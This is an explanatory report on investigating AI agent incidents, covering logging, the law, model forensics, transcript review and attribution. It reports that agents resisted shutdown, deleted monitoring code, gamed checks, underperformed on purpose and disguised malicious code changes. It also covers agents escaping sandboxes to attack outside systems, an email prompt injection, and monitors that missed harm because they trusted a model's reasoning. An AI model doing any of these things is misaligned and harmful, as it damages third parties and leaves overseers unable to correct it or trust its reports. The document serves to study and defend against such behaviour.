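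EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, that let an attacker obtain confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public still can't tell whether the assistant mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as suspicious and followed them anyway. The assistant's logs and reasoning might show which happened, and would help outsiders judge whether the fix was adequate.

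Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to make a longer list of records to keep for attacks on agents. It includes every change to an agent's stored memory, and whose identity and permissions the agent had each time it used a tool. They also want records of how much freedom the agent was formally given and how much it had in practice. If an agent writes code that exposes private data, for example, it matters whether a person clicked "approve" before the code went live. The AI Act's logging rules don't specifically require any of these details.

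### Privacy, trade secrets and computer-misuse law

Keeping everything would create privacy and security risks, because transcripts can contain users' medical questions, company documents and passwords. European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, which conflicts with saving full logs in case something goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered some approved customers agreements under which they store no data by default. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that a full investigation may be impossible in those cases, and suggest strict limits on who can have such an agreement.

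Trade secrets are another reason to withhold evidence, and OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited quotations from its agents' reasoning. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest separating what a company must record from what it must disclose. For instance, a court might see the full transcript while the public sees only a report with broad categories and no narrative. This would protect secrets, but the public report would be nearly useless for checking an investigation. The researchers also say someone might attack a company purely to force its confidential information into an incident report.

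Investigators can get into legal trouble over how they collect evidence. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, even for someone investigating an AI agent. Prosecutors used the law to convict Robert Morris for his 1988 worm, and Schneier on Security asked in August why nobody was charging OpenAI under it.

Reading public web pages carries fairly little legal risk. In 2022, a US appeals court found that collecting data from pages open to everyone probably does not break this law, although a website may still sue over its terms of use. The risk is greater when agents have left working passwords or keys in public. An investigator who copies the page has a defence, but one who tries a key to see whether it works may be committing the same offence as the agent. Instead of trying any, the Swarm traces team took the material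 to Hugging Face, which confirmed that the credentials no longer worked. Hugging Face also got logs from the agents' outside base, but volunteers should be wary of doing the same, because taking files from somebody else's server without permission could look like a break-in, whatever the motive.

Some governments have tried to protect well-meaning researchers. The US Justice Department told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. This is only a policy, so a later administration can withdraw it, and it doesn't prevent companies from suing. Portugal went further in 2025 and wrote an exemption into its cybercrime law. Researchers must meet several conditions, including deleting the data they obtained within ten days of the flaw being fixed. Deletion protects privacy, but an incident investigator who complied would destroy evidence that others need to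 check the findings.

Proposals to legally protect outside AI researchers mostly concern testing. Longpre and colleagues propose that companies such as OpenAI promise not to sue, but OpenAI's promise would not protect a volunteer investigator from a wiki's owner, a cloud host or Hugging Face. Much of the evidence that outsiders can reach is on systems like theirs, so protection for incident investigators would have to bind those parties too, which would probably require legislation. It would also need to let investigators keep evidence securely while a case is open. In return, it could require them not to try any credentials they find and to warn the owners of affected systems promptly.

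## Working out why a model did what it did

Suppose a company catches one of its agents deleting the code that monitors it. The agent may have misunderstood a request to make the system faster. If so, blocking destructive commands until a person approves them would be enough. But if the agent meant to escape monitoring, it would probably look for a way around the block, and the company would need much stronger precautions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses this example to argue for model forensics, the use of experiments and analysis to test why a model behaved as it did.

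In that essay, a harmful act is a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the model knowingly went against the user's wishes. This definition of "misalignment" is narrower than the one most companies use, because it depends on what the model knew.

### Five explanations for a harmful act

The model may have misread its instructions or its situation. Anthropic once found Claude Opus 4.5 inventing search results after testers had planted defamatory claims about the company in the real ones. A closer look showed that the model had mistaken the planted text for an attempt to hijack it, the kind of attack it had been trained to ignore. At first, it had seemed to be deceiving users to protect its developer. In another case, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even though their instructions forbade this. They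 stopped once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths.

A model may have acted as it did because its task was impossible. In the January incident that Anthropic found late, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it running, and it then broke into another organisation's machine. Anthropic tested this explanation by rerunning a research model from a point where its target had also disappeared. When the instructions included a way to quit without penalty, the model quit within four turns in every rerun.

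Imitation is a third possibility. At OpenAI, agents that saw others attacking Hugging Face usually joined in. Models can also imitate what people write. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that tried to change the mind of a volunteer who had rejected its code by publishing a personal attack on him. The agent may have been copying the many online quarrels in its training text, but its owner's instructions might explain the post equally well, and someone who reads the post can't see those instructions.

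Training may have rewarded a bad habit. Developers often reward models for completing tasks, and a model can learn to get the reward without doing the work as intended. This is called reward hacking. The habit may then appear in situations nobody considered during training.

Finally, the model may have an aim of its own, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining power. This is the most alarming explanation and has the least support so far. METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or to look as if they had. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

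More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, a habit learned in training may appear only when a task is impossible. People also disagree about how much needs explaining. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, one expert said of the 2026 incidents, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and worried that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind them. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, was more concerned that agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen routes their operators had not authorised. The instruction to hack explains why OpenAI's agents attacked something, but not why they attacked Hugging Face.

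### From a timeline to experiments

Anthropic's analysis of its own incidents is the most detailed public example of model forensics after real harm. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 had to find a fictional company's secret. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it.

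Anthropic began with a timeline of the model's 1,881 actions. The model reached the real internet at about action 30 and had settled on its plan by about action 70. At action 81 it wrote that a registration page "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it decided the internet was probably simulated. It published the package about 1,300 actions after that. The order matters because the model had already chosen its plan when it explained away the evidence that the internet was real.

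The next step is to state rival hypotheses and work out what each one predicts. If the evidence had genuinely fooled Mythos 5, it should also fool other copies of the model. When Anthropic showed fresh copies each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the systems were real. The model could recognise the evidence as real, so something about the long run had biased its reading.

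Anthropic then reran the model from chosen points in the transcript, changing what it saw. If the model acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed its behaviour, but it did not. At action 67, adding signs that the system was real raised the share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, with or without those signs. The model gave up its original route only when a line in the output stated outright that the host was on the live public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

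A reminder to stay within the task worked much better when it was recent. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model kept going partly because it had already started.

The same method gave a different answer for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic changed one feature of the transcript at a time:

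| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which the model acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| An operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more proof made no difference. Its behavior depended on whether it treated its actions as permitted. A developer that knew only that both models had attacked outsiders might have tried to fix both by making its tests look more obviously real, which would have helped with neither.

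Reruns also show how much of an outcome was chance. A third model, used only for research inside Anthropic, stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name, but when Anthropic reran it from the same point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anyone who had read only the original transcript would have given the model credit for stopping. A model can respond differently to identical input. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that earlier research had called this a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. Investigators can use many reruns to estimate how likely an act was, but not to replay the original decision.

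Asking the model why it acted is easy but unreliable. Mythos 5 normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when Anthropic told it the answer was private. *Why Did My Model Do That?* reports a similar problem in a test where a model could expose wrongdoing by email. Removing the ethical content from the scenario had the largest effect on whether the model spoke up, but ethics was not the reason it cited most often.

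Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the translation contained a sign that the environment was real. The company treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false translations. The reruns have weaknesses too. Another model had to simulate the responses of outside systems, and the edited transcripts still contained the model's earlier bad behaviour, which may have encouraged more of it.

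### The 2026 study of model forensics

Investigators of real incidents can't check their conclusions against a known answer, so they need somewhere to practise. The 2026 paper *Model Incrimination* describes six test environments in which models do worrying things. The researchers read a model's written reasoning for ideas about its motive, then tested those ideas by changing the environment. They accepted an explanation only when independent experiments supported it.

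In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, had to add an automatic check to a software library and save its work. The library already contained many errors, so the check blocked the model from saving. In 13% of runs it got around the check instead of fixing the errors, sometimes after writing "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work."

If the model was avoiding effort, it should cheat less when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. If it had mistakenly thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone, it should sometimes have given that advice when asked about the same situation in the third person, but it never did. The researchers concluded that Kimi had a real tendency to take the easier course.

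They then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove by letting it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. They expected it to choose a narrow review more often when it had cheated, but it didn't. This is some evidence that Kimi wasn't hiding anything, but it might have recognised the test, or not understood that a narrow review would protect it. The researchers found no substantial evidence of misalignment and warned that they could easily be wrong.

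The paper also reports that reward hacking is strategic in leading models but not in weaker ones, so innocent explanations become harder to assume as models improve. In a reply to *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a researcher who had studied OpenAI's o3 model complained that "the model is confused" was still an extremely common objection, even though confusion did not fully explain why o3 deliberately did badly on some tests. The researcher said o3 seemed at least partly to be avoiding consequences for its deployment or abilities. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten worrying behaviours that turned out to have benign explanations, and a list like that can make people too quick to assume that the next worrying behaviour has one too.

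### Looking for the cause in training

Even a good experiment on a finished model doesn't show how the model came to behave as it does. Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. Milder forms appeared in training but did not become more common as it went on. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website was simulated. The websites in those episodes really were simulated, so the model may have learned to assume this whenever it was unsure.

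Anthropic got its clearest result by training the model differently. It took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and added more tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure instead of getting around an obstacle. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. Anthropic had built early versions of these tasks before the release but left them out, partly because staff found the model more usable without them. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. An outsider with only the incident transcripts would never have learned of that decision.

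Outsiders can do similar work on models whose developers publish enough. Goodfire studied a harmful behaviour that appeared during one stage of training OLMo 2, an open model. Its researchers ranked the training examples by how much each had likely contributed to the behaviour, removed or reversed the top 30,000, and repeated that stage. They could compare the model before and after the stage because its developer had released intermediate versions.

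### What METR asked for in July

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and open the worst ones to deeper investigation, which independent researchers would lead or at least review thoroughly.

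METR's questions about the behaviour itself cover which models were involved and under what conditions, what safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it tried to deceive people or worked with other agents, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. On the cause, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would deal with the cause.

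To answer them, investigators would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- see complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with AI tools.

METR adds that retraining the model without parts of its training data would help in the most thorough investigations. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that narrower inquiries could first give the public and other affected parties the basic facts. The August inquiry at OpenAI was close to this quick first stage because its questions were restricted.

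How far an investigation can go without the model depends on the step:

| Step | What it requires | Possible without running the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Build a timeline | Transcripts and logs | Yes |
| State rival hypotheses | Transcripts, preferably with reasoning | Yes |
| Rerun the situation | The model and a copy of its environment | No |
| Change one feature at a time | The same | No |
| Look for the cause in training | Training data, and earlier versions of the model | Partly, by searching the data |

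*If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that investigators need both the model and the saved files the agent was working with, and that the agent may have used live outside services whose responses nobody can reproduce exactly.

Testing a different model is a poor substitute for testing the model involved. Anthropic tested eight Claude production models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, which included notes left by other agents, and none carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to reward hack carried it out in 38% of runs. This makes reward hacking a plausible explanation for the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, but it can't show how OpenAI's research model learned to behave as it did.

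### Using AI to read the transcripts

Large incidents produce far more text than people can read. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, it first filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. At one minute each, one person would need more than 75 years of full-time work to read them.

Wijk and colleagues used AI models to read the transcripts, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, despite its part in the attack. They found that these readers too readily accepted the agents' own view of events. In one transcript, an agent had proposed a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The first reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader's check suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change. The investigators saw no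 evidence that either reader had misled them intentionally.

Anthropic had a similar problem with one of its monitors. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model repeatedly claimed that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, since the same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. Investigators could run a reader with and without the reasoning and have a person look at the cases where the results differ.

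*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) recommends treating transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input when an AI system may be an adversary. Rein thinks current systems are still fairly bad at hiding what they do. Even so, an investigator should not rely on the suspect model alone to read this material.

A model from another developer is less likely to have the same blind spots, although it may share some because models learn from much of the same text. A developer may refuse to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on the developer's own machines avoids that problem.

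Combining readers helps because even a fairly accurate one raises many false alarms. Take 2,000 transcripts, of which 7% contain some behaviour, the same share that Wijk and colleagues estimated for false entries. Suppose a detector catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- 140 transcripts contain the behaviour, and the detector flags 126 of them.
- 1,860 do not, and it flags 93 of them by mistake.
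- It is therefore right in 126 of its 219 flags, or about 57%.

If only one transcript in 1,000 contained the behaviour, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct. Suppose a second reader with the same error rates checks the 219 flagged transcripts. About 96% of those it also flags would be real cases, but only if the two readers make their mistakes independently, which two copies of one model probably would not. The second check would also miss some real cases, leaving about 113 of the original 140.

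Nobody knows a detector's error rates until people have checked its results, including some of the transcripts it did not flag, since those are where they will find what it missed. Anthropic's staff designed their own AI graders and read flagged results, but they could not check everything. They trust comparisons, such as the reruns with and without a notice forbidding access, more than any single percentage, because a grader that is consistently too lenient will be too lenient on both sides.

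People can also read too much into finding nothing. Suppose an investigator reads 100 transcripts chosen at random and none shows an agent trying to warn a human. The true rate of such attempts could still be about 3%, because at that rate a sample of 100 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.97^100). As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the true rate is three divided by the number of transcripts read, so bringing it down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 transcripts.

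That calculation works only for a random sample. OpenAI chose the first 80 or so transcripts it gave Wijk and colleagues, so a behaviour missing from all of them could still have been common in the rest.

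## Working out whose system it was and who was behind it

Investigators can't rerun a model until they know which one to ask for. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI came forward and named its own models. When no company does that, outsiders have to rely on attribution, a reasoned judgement about which system, operator or sponsor was behind an act.

### Four separate questions

Attribution in an AI incident involves up to four questions:

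1. Was an AI system involved at all?
2. Which model was it?
3. Who operated it, meaning who set it running and could have stopped it?
4. Who, if anyone, sponsored the operator by ordering or paying for the work?

Investigators of ordinary cyberattacks have long made similar distinctions. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), Herbert Lin separated the machines used in an attack, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. When an AI agent operates the machines, there may be no person at the keyboard.

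Investigators may find that an AI agent was involved without learning whose it was or who was behind it. Hugging Face suspected an AI agent from the start, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, but could not tell whose. Investigators can also mistake scripts or people for AI agents, since simple scripts also work at superhuman speed and people can pose as agents. When Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026, the security company Wiz found that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was really an AI.

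A model's statements about its own identity are also unreliable. In December 2024, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek often identified itself to users as ChatGPT, probably because its training data included text generated by ChatGPT.

Identifying the model may not help investigators find the operator. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used in its own investigation, so finding it in an attack would reveal almost nothing about the attacker. Commercial products can leave better evidence. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* explains that this OpenAI product signs its requests cryptographically so that websites can verify them. But Cloudflare also lists the product as one that end users can control, so a valid signature proves that the request came from the product but doesn't show who gave the instructions.

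Working out who the operators were acting for is often the hardest step. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that "very likely originated in Russia". The operators wrote their instructions in Russian, disguised their location and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. Much of what they produced promoted an institute whose website said it was in Israel. OpenAI could read all the instructions, which no outsider could, but Russian-speaking operators might be working for a government, a marketing firm or themselves.

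In an accident, the fourth question may not arise. Nobody ordered OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

### How the wiki researchers reached OpenAI

The researchers who found the agents' posts on DseWiki had no signed requests and no transcripts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes their attribution of the posts to OpenAI as an educated guess, which the company later confirmed. TechSpot lists four clues the researchers had when they published. The table includes these clues and OpenAI's acknowledgement.

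| Clue | What someone would need to fake it |
|---|---|
| Names that referred to OpenAI | A keyboard |
| Traffic from Microsoft's cloud | A rented Microsoft server |
| Page requests from ChatGPT | A false label, or a ChatGPT account |
| Visits from OpenAI's own addresses | Access to OpenAI's network or the wiki's log |
| OpenAI's acknowledgement | OpenAI's willingness to take blame for someone else's agents |

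Seetharaman and Satter report that the names included "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Each name is weak evidence on its own, but a hoaxer would have had to maintain the pretence through thousands of edits on a site that almost nobody visited. The names could also have been a sincere mistake, given how DeepSeek's model described itself.

The cloud traffic adds little evidence about whose system it was. OpenAI sometimes uses Microsoft's cloud, but so do many other companies. collusion.wiki also records agents using Tor, a network that hides a visitor's location, and addresses at two other cloud providers, Amazon and DigitalOcean.

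According to OpenAI's documentation, the software labelled "ChatGPT-User" opens a page when a user's question calls for it. Known Agents' *What is ChatGPT-User?* warns that any bot can use this label, so a log entry alone doesn't prove that a request came from ChatGPT. Investigators can check whether it did with OpenAI's published verification method. But a genuine request could still come from any ChatGPT user, including a wiki reader who asked it to translate a page.

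The visits from OpenAI's addresses were the best of the original clues. They began on 21 June, and on 26 June the researchers counted 33 OpenAI-related addresses. That day accounted for 30% of the activity they attributed to people at the company. The visits would be hard for an outsider to fake, and they happened more than two months before the researchers published, so the visitors can't have been reacting to the news.

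The visits could still be innocent, since someone at OpenAI could have come across posts that used the company's name and gone to see what they were. But that wouldn't explain why the agents stopped the day after the first visit. The moderator's deletions probably don't explain the stop either, since they began on 2 June and the agents became much more active after that. The timing therefore strengthens the case, although one coincidence of dates can't settle it.

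OpenAI's acknowledgement on 5 September was much stronger evidence, because a company has little reason to admit to an embarrassing act that somebody else committed. It has more reason to understate what it did. Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI said its agents had used "wiki sites", but Axios wrote five days later that the company had acknowledged only the German wiki.

### Adding up the clues

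Investigators can use Bayes' rule to combine clues like these. They start with prior odds, a judgement of how likely the claim is before looking at the clues, and multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each clue. The ratio is how many times more likely the clue would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

In an illustrative calculation, an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4 that OpenAI ran the agents, because several other companies could have. The likelihood ratios are 3 for the names, 2 for the cloud traffic and 20 for the company visits. Multiplying 1/4 by all three gives odds of 30 to 1, or a probability of about 97%. Without the visits, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, or 60%, which is far too weak to support a public accusation.

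Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent, meaning that knowing one clue doesn't change how likely the others are, both if the claim is true and if it is false. The wiki clues may not be independent. A hoaxer who chose OpenAI-style names might also rent a Microsoft server to make the story fit. In that case, once the names are counted, the cloud traffic is no more likely with real OpenAI agents than with a hoax, and its ratio falls to 1. The names could also have attracted OpenAI's staff to the site. If so, staff visits are fairly likely even if the agents belong to someone else, and the ratio for the visits might fall from 20 to 4.

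| Assumption | Odds that OpenAI ran the agents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three clues are independent | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| A hoaxer would also fake the cloud traffic | 15 to 1 | 94% |
| The names attracted OpenAI's staff | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Both | 3 to 1 | 75% |

The clues are the same in every row. An investigator who treats them as independent would put the chance of a false accusation at about 3%, when it could be 25%. More clues of the same kind, such as another thousand OpenAI-style names, would mostly repeat what the first thousand showed. An independent source, such as the two people who told Reuters that the agents were OpenAI's, can change the odds a lot.

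By 5 September, OpenAI had admitted to one case, so it was reasonable after that to start with much higher odds that similar posts from the same weeks also came from OpenAI. But investigators who expect to find OpenAI may stop considering anyone else.

### Weaker links in later cases

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced on 5 October that it had found agent activity on its sites. It believes that OpenAI operated the agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). The agents made unapproved edits, almost all of them tests on pages that ordinary readers don't see, and tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool. Their traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May.

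The foundation published a list of the edits, so others can compare them with the German posts. But it searched mainly for agents that OpenAI operated, so its results can't show how much of this activity came from other companies. The foundation said it "believes" OpenAI agents did these things, while Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, stated it as fact.

News coverage also went beyond the evidence about an attempt to hack a US Education Department website. On 25 September, Transluce told the department about the crude attempt, which took place on 17 June during more than 200,000 automated requests. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) described the culprits as agents "appearing to originate from OpenAI". DiMolfetta's (2026) headline, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, has no such qualification.

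Five days later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described this attempt in detail, along with another against Canada's national archive. Transluce said it did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", though the tactics were consistent with activity that others had traced to the company (Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US and Canadian Government Sites* (2026)). Either Transluce had become more cautious or the first reports had left out a caveat. OpenAI had disclosed on 25 September that its models had accessed public data on Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission sites, and readers could easily have assumed the admission covered the Education Department too.

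One clue in that case could have pointed to the wrong company. The agents seemed to be looking for the answer to a question about school counsellors and bullying from DeepSearchQA, a test Google created. But any developer can use a published test, so the question suggests what the agents were doing but doesn't identify who ran them.

### Anthropic's report of Chinese espionage

Developers have much better evidence than outsiders about their own models, but outsiders may not be able to check it. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported on the espionage campaign it had detected that September, in which a group used Claude against technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each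 operation. It said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state had sponsored the group. China denied involvement.

Critics objected mainly that they couldn't check any of this. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the report gave no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, for other organisations to search for in their own logs. Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group, a security company, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get open models regulated out of existence. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since its report recommended using AI for defence.

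The report also contained an error. Anthropic first wrote that the attackers made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Some of these criticisms have reasonable replies. The attackers relied largely on widely available tools, so a list of fingerprints would have helped defenders less than usual. Anthropic said it had notified the victims and worked with the authorities, who could see more than the public. It also reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, including passwords that didn't work, which would be odd to include if the report were meant as advertising. In December 2025, Logan Graham, who led Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, discussed the campaign in testimony to Congress.

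The missing evidence matters less for identifying the model, because the activity took place on Anthropic's own service and the company was very unlikely to be wrong that it was Claude. The 80–90% figure is harder to assess without that evidence. It describes a share of the tactical work, and a person who chooses the targets and approves each break-in may make few decisions but still control the operation. Anthropic could have let outsiders test the figure by publishing redacted transcripts, as it later did for one of Claude's own incidents in 2026.

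The claim about China needed outside evidence most, but Anthropic published very little to support it. Prompts and account details can show how a group works, but linking the group to a government usually requires comparing its activity with earlier attacks. If Anthropic had published indicators of compromise, other security companies could have compared the group with those they already tracked.

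By the end of 2025, no victim had publicly confirmed the account and no government had published evidence. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made the technical claim much easier to believe, because about 700 agents did similar work with nobody directing them. Those agents ran on newer models, so the attack doesn't prove what Claude did in 2025. It also isn't evidence about whether China was responsible.

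### The Binance theft

Investigators named a sponsor for the Binance theft while people still disagreed about AI's role in it. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange in late October 2026. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean hacking operation (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered in November, described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

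Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the AI tool involved belonged to Binance, that it was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI. On that account, a phrase like "AI-assisted theft" is misleading because it suggests that the thieves brought the AI.

If Segal is right, both Binance and the thieves operated the AI. Binance had put the tool into use and was responsible for what it could access, while the thieves controlled it during part of the attack. The thieves may never have had their own AI system for an investigator to find.

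How much the tool mattered is a separate dispute. The test is whether the thieves could have taken the money without it. The tool's logs would show what it did for them, but an investigator would also need to know what other access they had by then. Binance holds most of that evidence, and it has an interest in how people see its security.

The FBI named North Korea without needing to resolve any of this. Investigators of cryptocurrency thefts can follow stolen money through public transaction records and compare its path with those from earlier thefts, whatever tools the thieves used.

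### Proposals for an independent attribution body

Accusations between governments have the same weakness as Anthropic's report, because the accuser often keeps the evidence to itself. In 2016, Microsoft proposed an international body of experts from governments, companies and universities to attribute major cyberattacks. With funding from Microsoft, the research organisation RAND developed a different version in *Stateless Attribution* (2017), by John Davis, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues. The report found that attribution lacked common standards and that the public often had reason to distrust attributions.

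RAND's team proposed a "Global Cyber Attribution Consortium" of technical, legal and policy experts. Governments would have no formal role, to keep them from steering the results. The consortium would investigate major cyberattacks but not punish anyone. It would publish its findings with its evidence, methods and level of confidence, so that others could challenge the findings.

It would also leave out much of what governments know. When the FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, many outside experts found the public evidence thin. The New York Times later reported that American intelligence already had access to North Korea's networks. An independent body could not have seen that evidence unless officials shared some of it, and its members would then have had to ask the public to trust them, just as the officials had.

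Open evidence is sometimes enough to identify who was behind an attack. In 2013, Mandiant, an American security company, published a report tracing years of hacking to a unit of the Chinese army, with thousands of indicators that others could check. The United States charged five officers from that unit the next year. But Mandiant had spent years collecting data from its clients, and a new investigative body would start without such data.

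Governments may also refuse to cooperate. Many want to decide for themselves when to accuse another country, and the British attorney general said in 2018 that international law did not oblige states to publish their evidence. Past investigations of chemical attacks suggest that an international body can survive some opposition. Russia blocked the renewal of a UN-backed inquiry into attacks in Syria in 2017, but the following year a majority of states gave the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons the power to identify those responsible. That organisation already had a treaty and inspectors, but nothing comparable exists for cyberattacks or AI.

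A body that dealt only with AI accidents would find it easier to work out who ran an agent, because the best evidence is normally in a developer's records rather than a spy agency's. The body could send samples of suspicious posts to every large developer and ask each to search its transcripts. A match would settle most cases, but a report of no match would be less useful because even an honest company can miss one. Wikimedia's staff have found that large companies don't always know about all their own automated traffic, and Anthropic missed one of its own incidents in its first search.

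Developers could also make their agents easier to identify. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes identifiers that would let people affected by an AI system trace it. OpenAI already does part of this by signing requests from one of its products. But an agent that has left its test environment may reach a website by a route that adds no signature, so identifiers would probably work best for agents that operate as intended.

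### Whether volunteers or CERTs could do it

Volunteers can already answer the first question in many cases and sometimes the third. They publish their evidence, which RAND's plan also required, and they have no diplomatic relations to protect. Independent investigators have even answered the fourth. In February 2025, the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT linked a $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit to North Korean hackers on the day it happened, five days before the FBI did. But that investigation could use a complete public record of where the money went. With AI agents, volunteers can usually see only what the agents posted, and their best attribution so far depended on a wiki that happened to publish its visitors' addresses.

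CERTs have the contacts volunteers lack. A CERT could privately ask a cloud company to pass a question to its customer, or compare reports from victims in several countries. But it would be reluctant to blame anyone publicly because it relies on companies' goodwill. National CERTs also belong to governments, so their judgement about a foreign sponsor would face the same distrust RAND hoped to avoid.

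Both could help answer the first three questions if developers agreed to check their records when they receive a standard request. They are not well suited to naming a state sponsor, except where the evidence is as public as it was in the Bybit case.

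## What makes an outside investigation credible

Few people can check an investigation for themselves, so most have to decide whether to believe the investigators. The table lists seven things they can look at and scores volunteer collectives and CERTs on each. The scores are based on only a small number of cases, most of them from 2026.

| Part of credibility | Question to ask | Volunteer collective | CERT |
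|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Does anyone with a stake in the result pay the investigators? | Good | Good, unless its own government has a stake |
| Access | Could someone with a stake cut off the evidence? | Good | Fair |
| Editing | Could someone with a stake change the report? | Good | Fair |
| Competence | Have the investigators shown that they can do this kind of work? | Uneven | Good on software, unproven on model behaviour |
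| Data and methods | Can other people repeat the work? | Good | Poor for incidents |
| Right of reply | Could those named respond before publication? | Poor to fair | Good |
| Corrections | Do the investigators fix mistakes in public? | Too early to say | Good |

Companies have difficulty putting pressure on volunteers who work from public pages, because they can't withdraw access to those pages or edit a report they haven't seen. But they also can't reply to a report they haven't seen. Investigators can give a company a chance to reply and still keep control of the report by sending it their factual claims and a deadline, without the draft or any right to change it.

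Volunteers' training and motives are less certain. Anyone can join a Discord group, and someone who already worries about AI may mistake ordinary spam for a rogue agent. Publishing the data helps, because a reader who suspects bias can check the same 18,000 posts.

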